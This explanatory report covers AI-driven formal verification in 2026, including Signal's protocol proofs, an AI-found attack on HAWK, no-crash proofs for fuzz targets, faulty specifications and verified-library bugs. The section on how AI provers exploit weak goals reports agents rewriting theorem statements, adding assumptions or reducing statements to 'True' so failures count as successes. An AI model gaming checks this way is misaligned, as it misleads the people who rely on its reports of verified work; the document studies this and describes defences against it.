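The proofs cover the PQXDH handshake and the Triple Ratchet, which combines the Double Ratchet with SPQR. In simplified form, a ratchet computes each new message key from the previous one with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, then deletes the old key. Someone who steals the current key therefore cannot decrypt earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy. From time to time, the two phones also mix in a fresh shared secret. A thief who no longer has access to either phone doesn't know this secret and cannot decrypt the messages that follow, a property called post-compromise security. The agents proved both properties among their ten theorems, along with theorems about authentication and the secrecy of the handshake.

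The theorems give different kinds of assurance. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. They establish confidentiality, authenticity and both ratchet properties under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography. A symbolic proof establishes that the handshake stays secret from an attacker who later acquires a quantum computer. Signal added PQXDH and SPQR because of such attackers, but the proof against them still assumes ideal cryptography and gives no probability that an attack succeeds.

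The team also tested whether their specifications could catch real errors. They restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate copy of the program. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failed search for a proof, because a prover may also fail on a true theorem. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

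AlphaProof Code found no new flaws in the parts of Signal that it covered, while Cheval and colleagues found three attacks on the Double Ratchet. These results need not conflict, because a theorem rules out only the attacks that its definitions describe. Cheval's group examined the protocol under every possible combination of stolen keys, whereas a security theorem normally lists which key thefts it allows.

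DeepMind verified a small command-line tool for 64-bit ARM Linux, linked with version 0.105.4 of Signal's library. The tool sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the verification does not cover: the Android and iPhone apps, group chats, using one account on several devices, leaks through timing or power consumption, and key generation. DeepMind expects the results to apply to the apps if they run the protocol code unchanged, but nobody has proved that they do.

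Leaving out key generation matters because the theorems assume that the attacker cannot guess the keys. If a phone's random number generator produced only a million different keys, an attacker could try them all, even though the theorems would still be true.

The project took four weeks, while seL4 took 20 person-years. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the agents could draw on years of earlier analysis of Signal, some of it also machine-checked. DeepMind has not published the cost in dollars. According to VPNLab, Google says the method needs a great deal of computing, and Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before it can cover all the world's software.

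### Why hardness assumptions remain

Every security proof for public-key cryptography needs a hardness assumption, however good AI provers become at reductions. The public key usually determines the secret key, or at least a key that works just as well, so an attacker with unlimited time can try every possible secret key until one matches. Some secret-key methods don't need a hardness assumption. In a one-time pad, the users share a random key as long as the message and never reuse it. Every possible message then fits the ciphertext equally well, so no amount of computing helps the attacker.

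A public-key scheme is secure only if finding the secret key takes an attacker too long. Proving this for even one scheme would also prove P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. An attacker can quickly check a guess at the random choices used to generate the key by running the key generator with those choices and seeing whether the right public key comes out. If P = NP, there would therefore also be a fast way to find the key.

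P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. An AI might settle it, but even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any particular scheme is secure. It would only show that certain problems are hard in the worst case, while cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. Such a proof also would not establish how long an attack takes on keys of the size people use.

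Cryptographers believe in a hardness assumption mainly because many capable people have tried and failed to refute it, and AI can change this evidence quickly.

### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. It is based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The private key describes how to turn a disguised lattice back into the simplest one, in which all coordinates are whole numbers. This key makes it easy to find lattice points close to a given target, and each signature reveals such a point.

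HAWK's designers proved by reduction that anyone who can forge its signatures can also solve one-more-SVP, the problem of finding a new short vector in the disguised lattice when given a supply of random short ones. The proof treats the scheme's hash function as perfectly random, which is a common idealisation. The designers also had to assume that nobody can feasibly undo the disguise, since doing so would reveal the private key and make one-more-SVP easy too.

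In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had missed the attack in two years of reviewing the scheme. The model took 60 hours to find it, with about $100,000 in usage costs. Strength is usually measured in bits, so halving it would reduce the work of breaking a 128-bit-strength key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a large computing cluster could complete. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

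The attack is consistent with the reduction, which turns a forger into a solver for one-more-SVP. Anyone who recovers a private key can forge signatures, so if the reduction is correct, the attack shows that one-more-SVP is easier than the designers assumed. A machine-checked proof would have made no difference, because a proof checker takes the assumption as given. The theorem would still be true, but its bound would be much too weak to be useful.

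AI agents can now write a reduction for an established cryptographic scheme in hours, and they can also overturn the assumption behind a newer scheme in days. A finished reduction stays valid however capable attackers become, but the assumption it relies on has to be tested again with each generation of models. Developers can do some of this testing themselves by having the strongest available AI attack a scheme before anyone uses it, which is roughly what happened to HAWK.

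They can also avoid relying on a single assumption. PQXDH computes its key from two kinds of secret, one based on Diffie–Hellman and one from a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker must break both to get the key, so if an AI did to one what Claude did to HAWK, the other would still protect the conversation.

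## Proving that ordinary software cannot crash

When AI provers verified Signal and ML-KEM, standards and security definitions already specified what the code must do. Most software has no such specification. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that nobody has precisely defined even Python, one of the most widely used programming languages. Its reference manual covers normal use but few of the odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching the dictionary for it. Almost all Python code runs on a program called CPython, and in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. Because CPython serves as its own definition, it can't be wrong, so there is nothing to prove about it.

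Writing the missing specification would mean deciding what the program should do in every odd case. It is much easier to start with the property that no input can make the program crash, which nearly every program should have. This matters for security because programs constantly read images, archives and messages from strangers, and an attacker can often use a memory error to take control of the machine. Developers have also already written this property down in their fuzzing tests.

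### From a fuzz test to a theorem

To fuzz a library, a developer writes a short function, called a fuzz target or entry point, that takes an array of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, it could look like this:

```
fuzz_target(data, size):
    tree = parse(data, size)
    if tree exists: delete(tree)
    return 0
```

The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a common fuzzer, requires such functions, called fuzz targets, to tolerate any input, including empty, huge and malformed ones. Many memory errors don't cause a crash by themselves. For example, a program that writes one byte past the end of an array may damage the neighbouring data and carry on. Developers therefore often compile the target with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it detects an invalid memory access. They can also add assertions, which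 stop the program if a given condition is false. A target for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and assert that the output equals the original input.

Stated as a theorem, with a size limit on the input, the developer's intention reads:

*For every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. By default, libFuzzer doesn't generate inputs longer than 4,096 bytes if it has no examples to start from.

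### 239 entry points in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs of this kind for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are all part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes such software. The team compiled each test together with its library for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, and stated the expected outcome as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote the proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

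The accepted proofs total about 180 million lines, an average of 750,000 per entry point. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 per instruction.

Working on compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, as in the Signal proofs. A proof about a program's own source code can also miss errors in the supporting code that every program needs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that runs alongside every Lean program. A proof about the whole compiled program would have had to cover the runtime too. Working on compiled code also avoids the need to rewrite old C libraries in a language designed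 for verification.

The 239 entry points are only the successes, so the number is not a success rate. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets Claude could not prove, along with the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to check them.

### Bugs that random testing missed

Some targets did need changes, because the theorem was false. If an input can crash the program, no valid proof exists, and the goal where the AI prover gets stuck often shows which input to try. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML. When Claude had to fix a library, the theorem applies only to the fixed version, so the library's users are not protected until its maintainers accept and distribute the fix.

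LLVM's manual gives a small example where fuzzing works well, a function that crashes if its input starts with "HI!". Random guessing would hit these three bytes about once in 17 million attempts, but libFuzzer needed only about 1,800. It tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, so when an input starting with "H" gets one step further than the others, it keeps that input and varies it. If the function instead crashed only when a 32-bit checksum of the whole input had one particular value, no input would get partway to the crash, and the fuzzer would have to guess, with a chance of about one in four billion each time. An AI prover has to deal with the faulty branch in both cases, because a proof isn't finished until it shows that every branch is either safe or unreachable.

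The study also included a test with seven planted bugs, and random testing missed five of them. The sample is small, and the result must depend on how well the bugs were hidden and how long the fuzzer ran, but it is consistent with the hundreds of real bugs in libraries that Google had been fuzzing continuously.

Fuzzing still has an advantage over a failed proof attempt, because a crash is certain evidence of a bug. Fuzzing can also be very fast if someone has written the right test. LLVM's manual links to a tutorial on detecting Heartbleed in one second, though reviewers had missed that OpenSSL bug for two years. Proofs based on fuzz tests also depend on having the right tests, because they cover only the parts of a library that the chosen entry points reach.

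### 391 lines of C, 630,000 lines of proof

The proof for one of the libraries, cJSON, for example, is long mostly because it covers code that other programs also use, such as the standard C library. cJSON reads and writes JSON. It has 391 lines of C, and its proof has about 630,000 lines, of which only about a tenth concern cJSON itself.

| | Lines of C | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of C |
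|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| cJSON, own part of the proof | 391 | about 63,000 | about 160 |
| cJSON, whole proof | 391 | about 630,000 | about 1,600 |

The last ratio is misleading because it counts the proofs about the shared code but not the shared code itself. Even the ratio of 160 is seven times that of seL4, although seL4's theorem is much stronger than one that only rules out crashes and failed checks.

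As with the Signal proofs, much of the extra length probably comes from working on machine code. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, a line of C that compiles to five instructions needs 165 lines of proof, which is close to the figure for cJSON. An AI prover also has less reason than a person to keep its proofs short.

The shared part can be reused because its lemmas don't mention JSON. Take memcpy, the C function that copies a block of memory. A lemma about it might read:

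*If the source and the destination are valid blocks of n bytes that do not overlap, then memcpy returns, the destination holds a copy of the source, and the rest of the program's data is unchanged.*

Given a lemma about memcpy, a proof about any program that calls it only has to show that the blocks are valid and don't overlap at each call. The proof can then use the lemma's conclusion without looking at memcpy's instructions again. Each compiled program contains its own copy of memcpy, possibly at a different address, so the lemma has to hold at any address. With such lemmas, a second library of cJSON's size would need around 63,000 new lines.

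If the 180 million lines include the shared part again for every program, and the other libraries resemble cJSON, then about nine tenths of the lines repeat proofs about the same code, which makes the total less impressive.

Nobody has to read these proofs, but *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) gives two reasons their contents can still matter. A complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory, and someone has to repair the proof when the code changes. Repairs are a particular concern for compiled code, because a new compiler version can change the instructions even if the source stays the same. AI can make these repairs, but somebody has to run it for each new release.

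### What the machine model leaves out

Each theorem is about one file running in a simplified version of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The model allows only one thread, so the program does one thing at a time. Suppose a program checks that a length is at most 100 and then copies that many bytes. The length can't change between the check and the copy if there is only one thread, but a second thread could set it to 5,000 in between, and the copy would then overwrite other data.

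The programs are also statically linked, so all the library code they use is in the same file. Most programs on a normal Linux system load shared libraries when they start, and get whichever version is installed. A proof about one version does not apply to another. The model has a fixed amount of memory. On a computer with less free memory, a request for more can fail where it succeeded in the model, and programs that don't check for this often crash. The theorem also doesn't cover errors that need inputs of 64 MB or more, such as a 32-bit length that overflows at 2 GB.

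The choice of processor can matter even when the C code is the same:

```
char c = input[i];      /* suppose this byte is 200 */
kind = table[c];        /* the table has 256 entries */
```

C lets each platform decide whether a `char` can be negative. On RISC-V it normally can't, so the program reads entry 200 of the table, which exists. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, the same byte is read as −56, and the program reads memory before the start of the table. A valid proof for the RISC-V version would not cover the x86 version, which would still have the bug.

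### A whole program on an ordinary processor

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 have started to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with dynamic linking and glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Anthropic's programs used musl, a simpler C library.

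The difference is large even for strcmp, a basic function that compares two strings. In musl on RISC-V, strcmp has 14 instructions, including four jumps, and one exit. The version that glibc selected on Zellic's x86 machine has 316 instructions, 45 jumps and 12 exits, because it is hand-optimised for speed. Before its own code begins, a plain C program that uses glibc on x86 also tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions as one that uses musl on RISC-V.

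The project began in mid-September 2026 and published its first results on 30 October. Using AI models and human guidance, the team built a model of x86 programs in Lean and proved a security property of a complete program linked with glibc. The proof covers the program from when Linux starts it, through glibc's setup, memory allocation, input and output, until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof for such a program from end to end.

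The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. It allows the program to get stuck or crash earlier, during glibc's start-up, but limits what the program may do in that case, such as what it may print. This exception seems fairly harmless, since anyone can run the program and see that it normally starts, but it makes the theorem weaker than a guarantee that the program never crashes.

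Other assumptions restrict the result more. The processor must match the one in the team's development machine, because glibc uses different versions of strcmp on different processors. The kernel must not refuse requests for memory, nothing outside the program may interfere with it, and glibc must run with its default settings. Like Anthropic's programs, this one is statically linked and single-threaded.

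Zellic's result therefore covers a more realistic processor and C library, but so far only for a few programs rather than 123 libraries. Eleven days later, Chaudhuri and colleagues published their Signal proofs for ARM, so by mid-November 2026 both main processor families had machine-code proofs.

### Flaws that never cause a crash

A program can satisfy the no-crash theorem and still let an attacker in. sunshowers (2026), in *\*sshole, or when are we finally going to get rid of C?*, describes a recent example involving musl and sshd, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers. Unix systems store a hash of each password, and an account with "\*" in place of the hash is locked. Since 2012, musl's password-hashing function has also returned "\*" if the password is too long to hash. When someone tries to log in to a locked account, sshd hashes the password anyway, so that its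 response time doesn't reveal that the account is locked:

```
stored hash of the locked account:           "*"
musl's hash of a password of 257 letters:    "*"
the two are equal, so the login succeeds
```

A stranger could log in this way to affected systems, including the official Alpine Linux image for Amazon's cloud, possibly with full control of the machine. The login causes no crash or memory error.

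The standard requires this function to return a null pointer, C's marker for "no result", when it fails. Musl's developers departed from this because some programs did not check for the null pointer, and such programs normally crash when they try to use it. A theorem that these programs never crash would therefore be false with the standard behaviour but could be true with musl's, even though musl's behaviour made a much worse attack possible.

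Such flaws are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they are hard to find because they break rules that developers never wrote down and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can rule out a logic bug only after someone has stated the rule it would break.

Where a written standard exists, AI can already prove more about ordinary code than that it won't crash. In the October study, according to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the zlib format. For Python, which has no such standard, the team had AI write an interpreter for part of the language in Rust, together with a proof that it follows CPython's rules. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed in 99.95 percent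 of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

Andrews and Zhang had agents running Anthropic's Opus 5.5 copy CPython itself into Lean, function by function. The agents test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they try to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviews the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the work covered 16 percent of CPython. The proofs are about the Lean copies, so only the tests and reviews connect them to the program people run. Writing down exactly what each function does also led to 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

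## Whether the proved statement is the one people meant

The Lean copies of CPython's functions describe what Python does, but most proofs need a description of what a program should do. The argument for AI provers assumes that people can write that description correctly.

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a non-empty list. A correct specification requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. A proof about this function can mislead its users in three ways.

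The specification can be wrong. If someone writes the second condition as "every number in the list is smaller than the result", no program can satisfy both conditions, because the result is itself in the list.

A specification can include only correct requirements and still be too weak. Without the first condition, a function that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, would satisfy the specification. A sorting specification is also too weak if it doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

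The specification can also be correct while the fault is in code it does not cover. If the code that reads the list from a file skips the last line, the function correctly returns the largest number it was given, which may not be the largest in the file.

People often notice a wrong specification because the proof fails even when the program is correct. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nobody has a reason to recheck it. A fault in code the theorem doesn't cover has no effect on the proof.

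### An audit of 161 specifications

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) measured how often such errors occur in CLEVER, a benchmark for AI systems that write verified Lean programs. Each of its 161 small programming problems has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. The AI has to write its own specification from the description and prove that specification equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference.

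The team gave all the problems to three coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5. An agent could report that a task was impossible if it gave an argument or a counterexample. The team concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. The list of faults came from Claude's runs, but the other two agents independently flagged nearly all of the same problems. Earlier automated testing of the specifications had flagged only 18.

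In 48 of the 80, the author had made a typical mistake in expressing an idea in Lean. The most common one, in 15 problems, was to write "and" where "if … then" belonged. In a specification for a sorted array of length n, it would look like this:

```
wrong:   for every i,   i + 1 < n   and    a[i] <= a[i+1]
right:   for every i,   if i + 1 < n  then  a[i] <= a[i+1]
```

The first line states that every whole number is smaller than n − 1, which is false, so no program can satisfy it. In another 12 problems, Lean grouped the logical symbols differently than the author expected. Twenty-one faults came from misreading the English description. Two problems also depended on conjectures that were open at the time, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime Fibonacci numbers.

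These faults changed the agents' scores in both directions:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs proved against the reference (of 161) | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| … where the reference or a definition it uses was faulty | 34 | 33 | 24 |
| Programs proved against a sound reference (of 78) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Both halves solved by CLEVER's own rule (of 161) | 55 | 56 | 35 |
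| Both halves solved with the agent's own defensible specification (of 157) | 151 | 142 | 118 |

CLEVER's rule makes the agents look much worse than they are, because an agent that writes a correct specification cannot prove it equivalent to a faulty one. When CLEVER came out in 2025, the best systems solved one of the 161 problems under this rule, though they used older models and had only ten minutes per problem.

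The second row matters more to anyone who relies on proofs. A third of the programs that Claude proved correct had a faulty specification, and Lean accepted every one of those proofs. Claude proved a program correct for 13 of the 17 problems where the type of error suggests that the specification was too weak, but for only 21 of the other 64 faulty problems. Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the faults, while comparing the reference specification with a second one written from the same description revealed most of them.

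Even the equivalence test has a gap. It checks whether every program that satisfies one specification also satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either, the specifications pass trivially, however different they are. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest closing the gap by also requiring a program that provably satisfies each specification.

CLEVER's reference specifications probably had less scrutiny than a specification for Signal or Windows would get, so the error rate of one half should not apply to such projects. But they were also very easy to write, since each covered a single function of the kind found in programming exercises.

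### lean-zip

Working without human help, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and its proofs. *Why Lean?* (De Moura, 2026) presented it on 1 April 2026 under the heading "zlib: AI Proved It Correct". The main theorem about lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, at every compression level. A later version replaces the one-gigabyte limit with a limit that the caller chooses.

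*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a verified library. The researcher deleted the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified, and told Claude to look for vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with nearly 106 million executions, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which it called one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed. It did find two defects that an attacker could reach through the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives.

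The header of a ZIP file records the length of the compressed data. lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the length against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a length of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The defect was in lean-zip itself, but in a module about which the agents had proved nothing.

The second defect occurs when the header gives a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest 64-bit number. Lean's runtime adds 24 bytes for its own use, and the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves a block of about 23 bytes and reads the file into it as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. This buffer overflow was in the runtime, which is part of the trusted base. Lean (2026) fixed it on 14 April, and such a request now ends in an out-of-memory error.

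Neither defect contradicts the theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. An attacker would send other data. The theorem also does not require lean-zip to read files made by other programs, and the evidence that it can is mainly that it passed zlib's tests. The proofs seem to have worked for the code they covered, but "proved correct" suggested that they covered the whole library.

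### Errors in verified cryptographic libraries

The faults in lean-zip lay outside its theorems. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports faults inside specifications and proofs as well. It examines libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries by Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Specialists had verified parts of libcrux in F\*, a language for writing programs together with proofs. Kobeissi lists 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification, nine in code without proofs and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, has an interest in the outcome because it sells audits and has since released a rival to hpke-rs. But anyone can check most of these faults with a little arithmetic.

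One of them is a single wrong constant. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers to d bits. To expand such a number y again, the standard computes 3329 × y / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, and then rounding down. The F\* specification added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329 and belongs in the compression function just above it. With d = 1, this gives:

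| y | Specification | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1664) / 2 = 832 | (0 + 1) / 2 → 0 |
| 1 | (3329 + 1664) / 2 → 2496 | (3329 + 1) / 2 = 1665 |

The specification is wrong on every input for 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits, and on 640 of 2,048 inputs for 11 bits. Symbolic Software reports that it is wrong on every input for all the sizes ML-KEM uses, which is incorrect for 11 bits.

The Rust code had the right constant, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the error. But F\* did not check that proof, because the project's build settings made it "admit" the module, which means accepting its proofs unchecked. The documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified. Because of the same settings, F\* also missed a second error, a missing inverse NTT in the specification of encryption. In another module admitted by default, a lemma stated that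 numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into one bit.

The fourth fault concerns ML-DSA, the signature standard. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) shows that the definition of a processor's multiplication instruction multiplied x by x instead of by y. F\* never checked this definition, because the developers had hidden it from the solver and supplied unproved axioms about the instruction instead. The article concludes that every proof built on these axioms is unsound. This seems somewhat too strong, since the axioms describe the real instruction correctly and only the hidden definition contradicts them. But checking the axioms against the definition would have exposed the error, and nobody had done so.

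The faults in unverified code were more dangerous to users. A program that checks ML-DSA signatures must reject any containing numbers that are too large. In the smallest version of the scheme, the numbers must be below 130,994, but libcrux set the limit at 262,066. Since the format cannot represent anything above 131,072, the check never rejected a signature. A malicious signer could create signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs refused. The error stayed in the code for 14 months. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse numbers that must never repeat. RustSec published a warning about this, *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026). Another bug, in byte-order handling, made decryption fail for Signal users.

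Cryspen replied on 12 February 2026. Bhargavan (2026) argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verification lets reviewers concentrate on the unverified code, where bugs usually turn up. The developers of HACL\* had found errors in its specifications only twice in nine years of use. Bhargavan wrote of libcrux that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software published the first three specification and proof faults in response to this sentence.

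Both sides have a point. In all four cases, the Rust code that people run was correct, so Bhargavan's sentence holds if "code" means the program. But people who choose a verified library expect someone to have checked a proof of the right statement, and nobody had done that for the functions with the wrong constant and the missing transform. Bhargavan announced clearer documentation, and Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs it fixed. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, whose maintainers manage them better by running the proofs on every change and stating clearly what the proofs cover.

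### How AI provers exploit weak goals

Specialists made these errors by accident, but an AI prover can also benefit from them, because developers train it to get proofs accepted. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning about backdoors in proof assistants, that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these". Training can also reward an AI for exploiting errors in the statement it has to prove.

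The crudest way for an agent to get a false success is to change the statement it has to prove. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi often added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote a specification it was supposed to leave alone, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The agents that ported CompCert had likewise reduced over a thousand statements to "True". To prevent this, Sosso and colleagues added a program that restores the original text, tells the agent what it did wrong and lets it continue, but records a failure if the agent keeps making such edits.

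Such a comparison does not help if the statement was too weak from the start, because the agent has no need to change it. Someone who writes a sorting program by hand will sort the list even if the specification only requires the output to be in order. An AI whose only goal is an accepted proof could write a program that always returns an empty list, since the proof then takes one line. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. The specification therefore has to state more of what the program should do than it did when a person wrote the program and knew what it was for.

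### Ways to check a specification

If there is a public standard, the specification can follow it line by line, as Microsoft's does for SymCrypt. The missing inverse NTT in libcrux would then be fairly easy to see, because the standard has two nearly identical lines, each with an inverse transform, and libcrux's specification had it in only one. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic systems, also sometimes takes specifications from an independent authoritative source, which makes it less likely that one misunderstanding ends up in both the program and its specification.

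Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises Kobeissi's similarly simple review method as four steps that need only a text editor and command-line tools. The reviewer finds which modules the build settings admit or exclude, compares the constants and steps in the specification with the standard, confirms that the solver receives the proof goals, and checks the advertising against these findings.

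An executable specification can also be tested on official examples. In libcrux, almost any example of ML-KEM encryption would have revealed the missing transform, because without it the specification gives a ciphertext that differs from the official one for virtually every input. Examples made from valid inputs are less useful for testing checks that only matter under attack. Cryspen ran standard test vectors on libcrux, but an honest signer never produces the oversized numbers that the ML-DSA check should have caught. Symbolic Software's *Crucible* (2026) therefore collects tests that target errors found in real audits, including the ML-DSA error.

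Engineers can also try to prove consequences that should follow from the specification. For example, sorting a list that is already sorted should leave it unchanged. This follows from the full specification of sorting but not from the one that doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input, so the failed proof would expose the omission. Trying to prove that zero expands to zero would have exposed the error in the specification of ML-KEM's rounding function. Engineers can similarly give the prover programs with known faults and check whether the specification rules them out, as Google DeepMind did with two old bugs in Signal.

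All of these checks still depend on people who read the specification and know what it should mean, as the expert reviewers did for Signal. CLEVER shows that people who only write and reread a specification can miss a great deal, even when it is a few lines long.

### What AI can draft and what it has to ask

In the CLEVER audit, Claude's first attempts at writing specifications contained errors of their own in 10 of 161 problems, compared with 80 faulty human-written references. After the team added short guidelines and examples to the prompt, this fell to two. Claude's mistakes were mostly missing constraints, which make a specification too weak. These results call for caution because the agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, although the team inspected Claude's judgements. The problems also come from HumanEval, a public test from 2021, so the models have probably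 seen many discussions of them.

AI had more trouble guessing which of several reasonable meanings the author had chosen. With the guidelines, the number of defensible specifications rose from 147 to 157, but the number equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. The AI's specifications and the references mostly differed on inputs at the edge of what the function should handle. For example, "Return the largest number in the list" leaves open whether the function should report an error or return zero for an empty list, or whether the specification should exclude empty lists.

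Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write down "all and only" the admissible readings of the 105 problems where its guided attempt had not matched the reference. It produced 290 specifications. Many of these problems had a faulty reference that no correct reading could match. Claude found the author's reading for nine of the 24 that had a sound reference. Across all its runs, it wrote defensible specifications but never the intended one for 13 problems with a sound reference.

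More capable models will not necessarily do better here, because the description does not contain the missing information, but they can ask for it. An AI that has written two readings of the description can look for an input on which they differ and ask which result is intended. Someone who has never seen Lean can answer a question like "should an empty list give an error or zero?" Sosso and colleagues propose something similar for future benchmarks, in which a language model finds and resolves ambiguities until only one reading is left.

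This would take much less human time than writing specifications by hand, but the time would grow with the size of the software. In CLEVER, 13 of the 80 problems with a sound reference left such a choice open. At that rate, a library with 1,000 functions would raise about 160 questions, and larger systems would add questions about how their parts should work together. Someone also has to know the answers, as the owner of a sorting function usually does, but it is much less clear who could say exactly which effects of an AI system's actions count as harm.

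## Whether the checker and the model of the machine can be trusted

A fault in the proof checker can do more damage than a wrong specification, which affects only one theorem, because it can let through a proof of any statement, including correctly written ones. In December 2025, Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" a small checker. In April 2026, de Moura warned that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning would find every shortcut, and called the kernel "the one thing they can't fake". Three months later, somebody published an AI-assisted invalid proof that Lean's kernel accepted.

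### What a kernel does

Lean stores a proof as an expression, and its kernel works out what that expression proves. Suppose f is a proof that P implies Q, and h is a proof of P. Then f applied to h is a proof of Q. If h proves R instead, the kernel rejects f applied to h. The kernel checks the whole expression this way and compares the result with the theorem the user stated.

Because a kernel is small, people can write a second version from scratch or even prove the kernel correct. But a kernel has to do more than combine implications. Lean's kernel also processes definitions of new data types, which takes a good deal of bookkeeping, and it relies on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers.

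### False claims that need no kernel bug

Lean accepts this file:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem wrong_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms wrong_sum
```

The first line adds an assumption and the second uses it as a proof. The third makes Lean list the assumptions behind the theorem, including `shortcut`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other name in the list is a warning. If a proof is left unfinished with `sorry`, that shows up in the list too.

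Checking a long calculation step by step in Lean's kernel can be slow, so a user may have Lean compile the calculation, run it outside the kernel, and accept the answer unchecked. Anyone relying on the proof must then trust the compiler and the runtime as well as the kernel.

Faults outside the kernel can also make Lean's display misleading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof exploits a fault in the function that extracts part of a string. Trail of Bits found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

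Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny files, all of which compile, to see which check catches which trick. One contains no trick, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one counts 1 as a prime number. Checking the list of axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the proof with a kernel exposed a third, which had bypassed the kernel the first time. The other three changed a definition or a type, and every kernel accepted them, so only a person who read the definitions could notice.

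### The Collatz "disproof"

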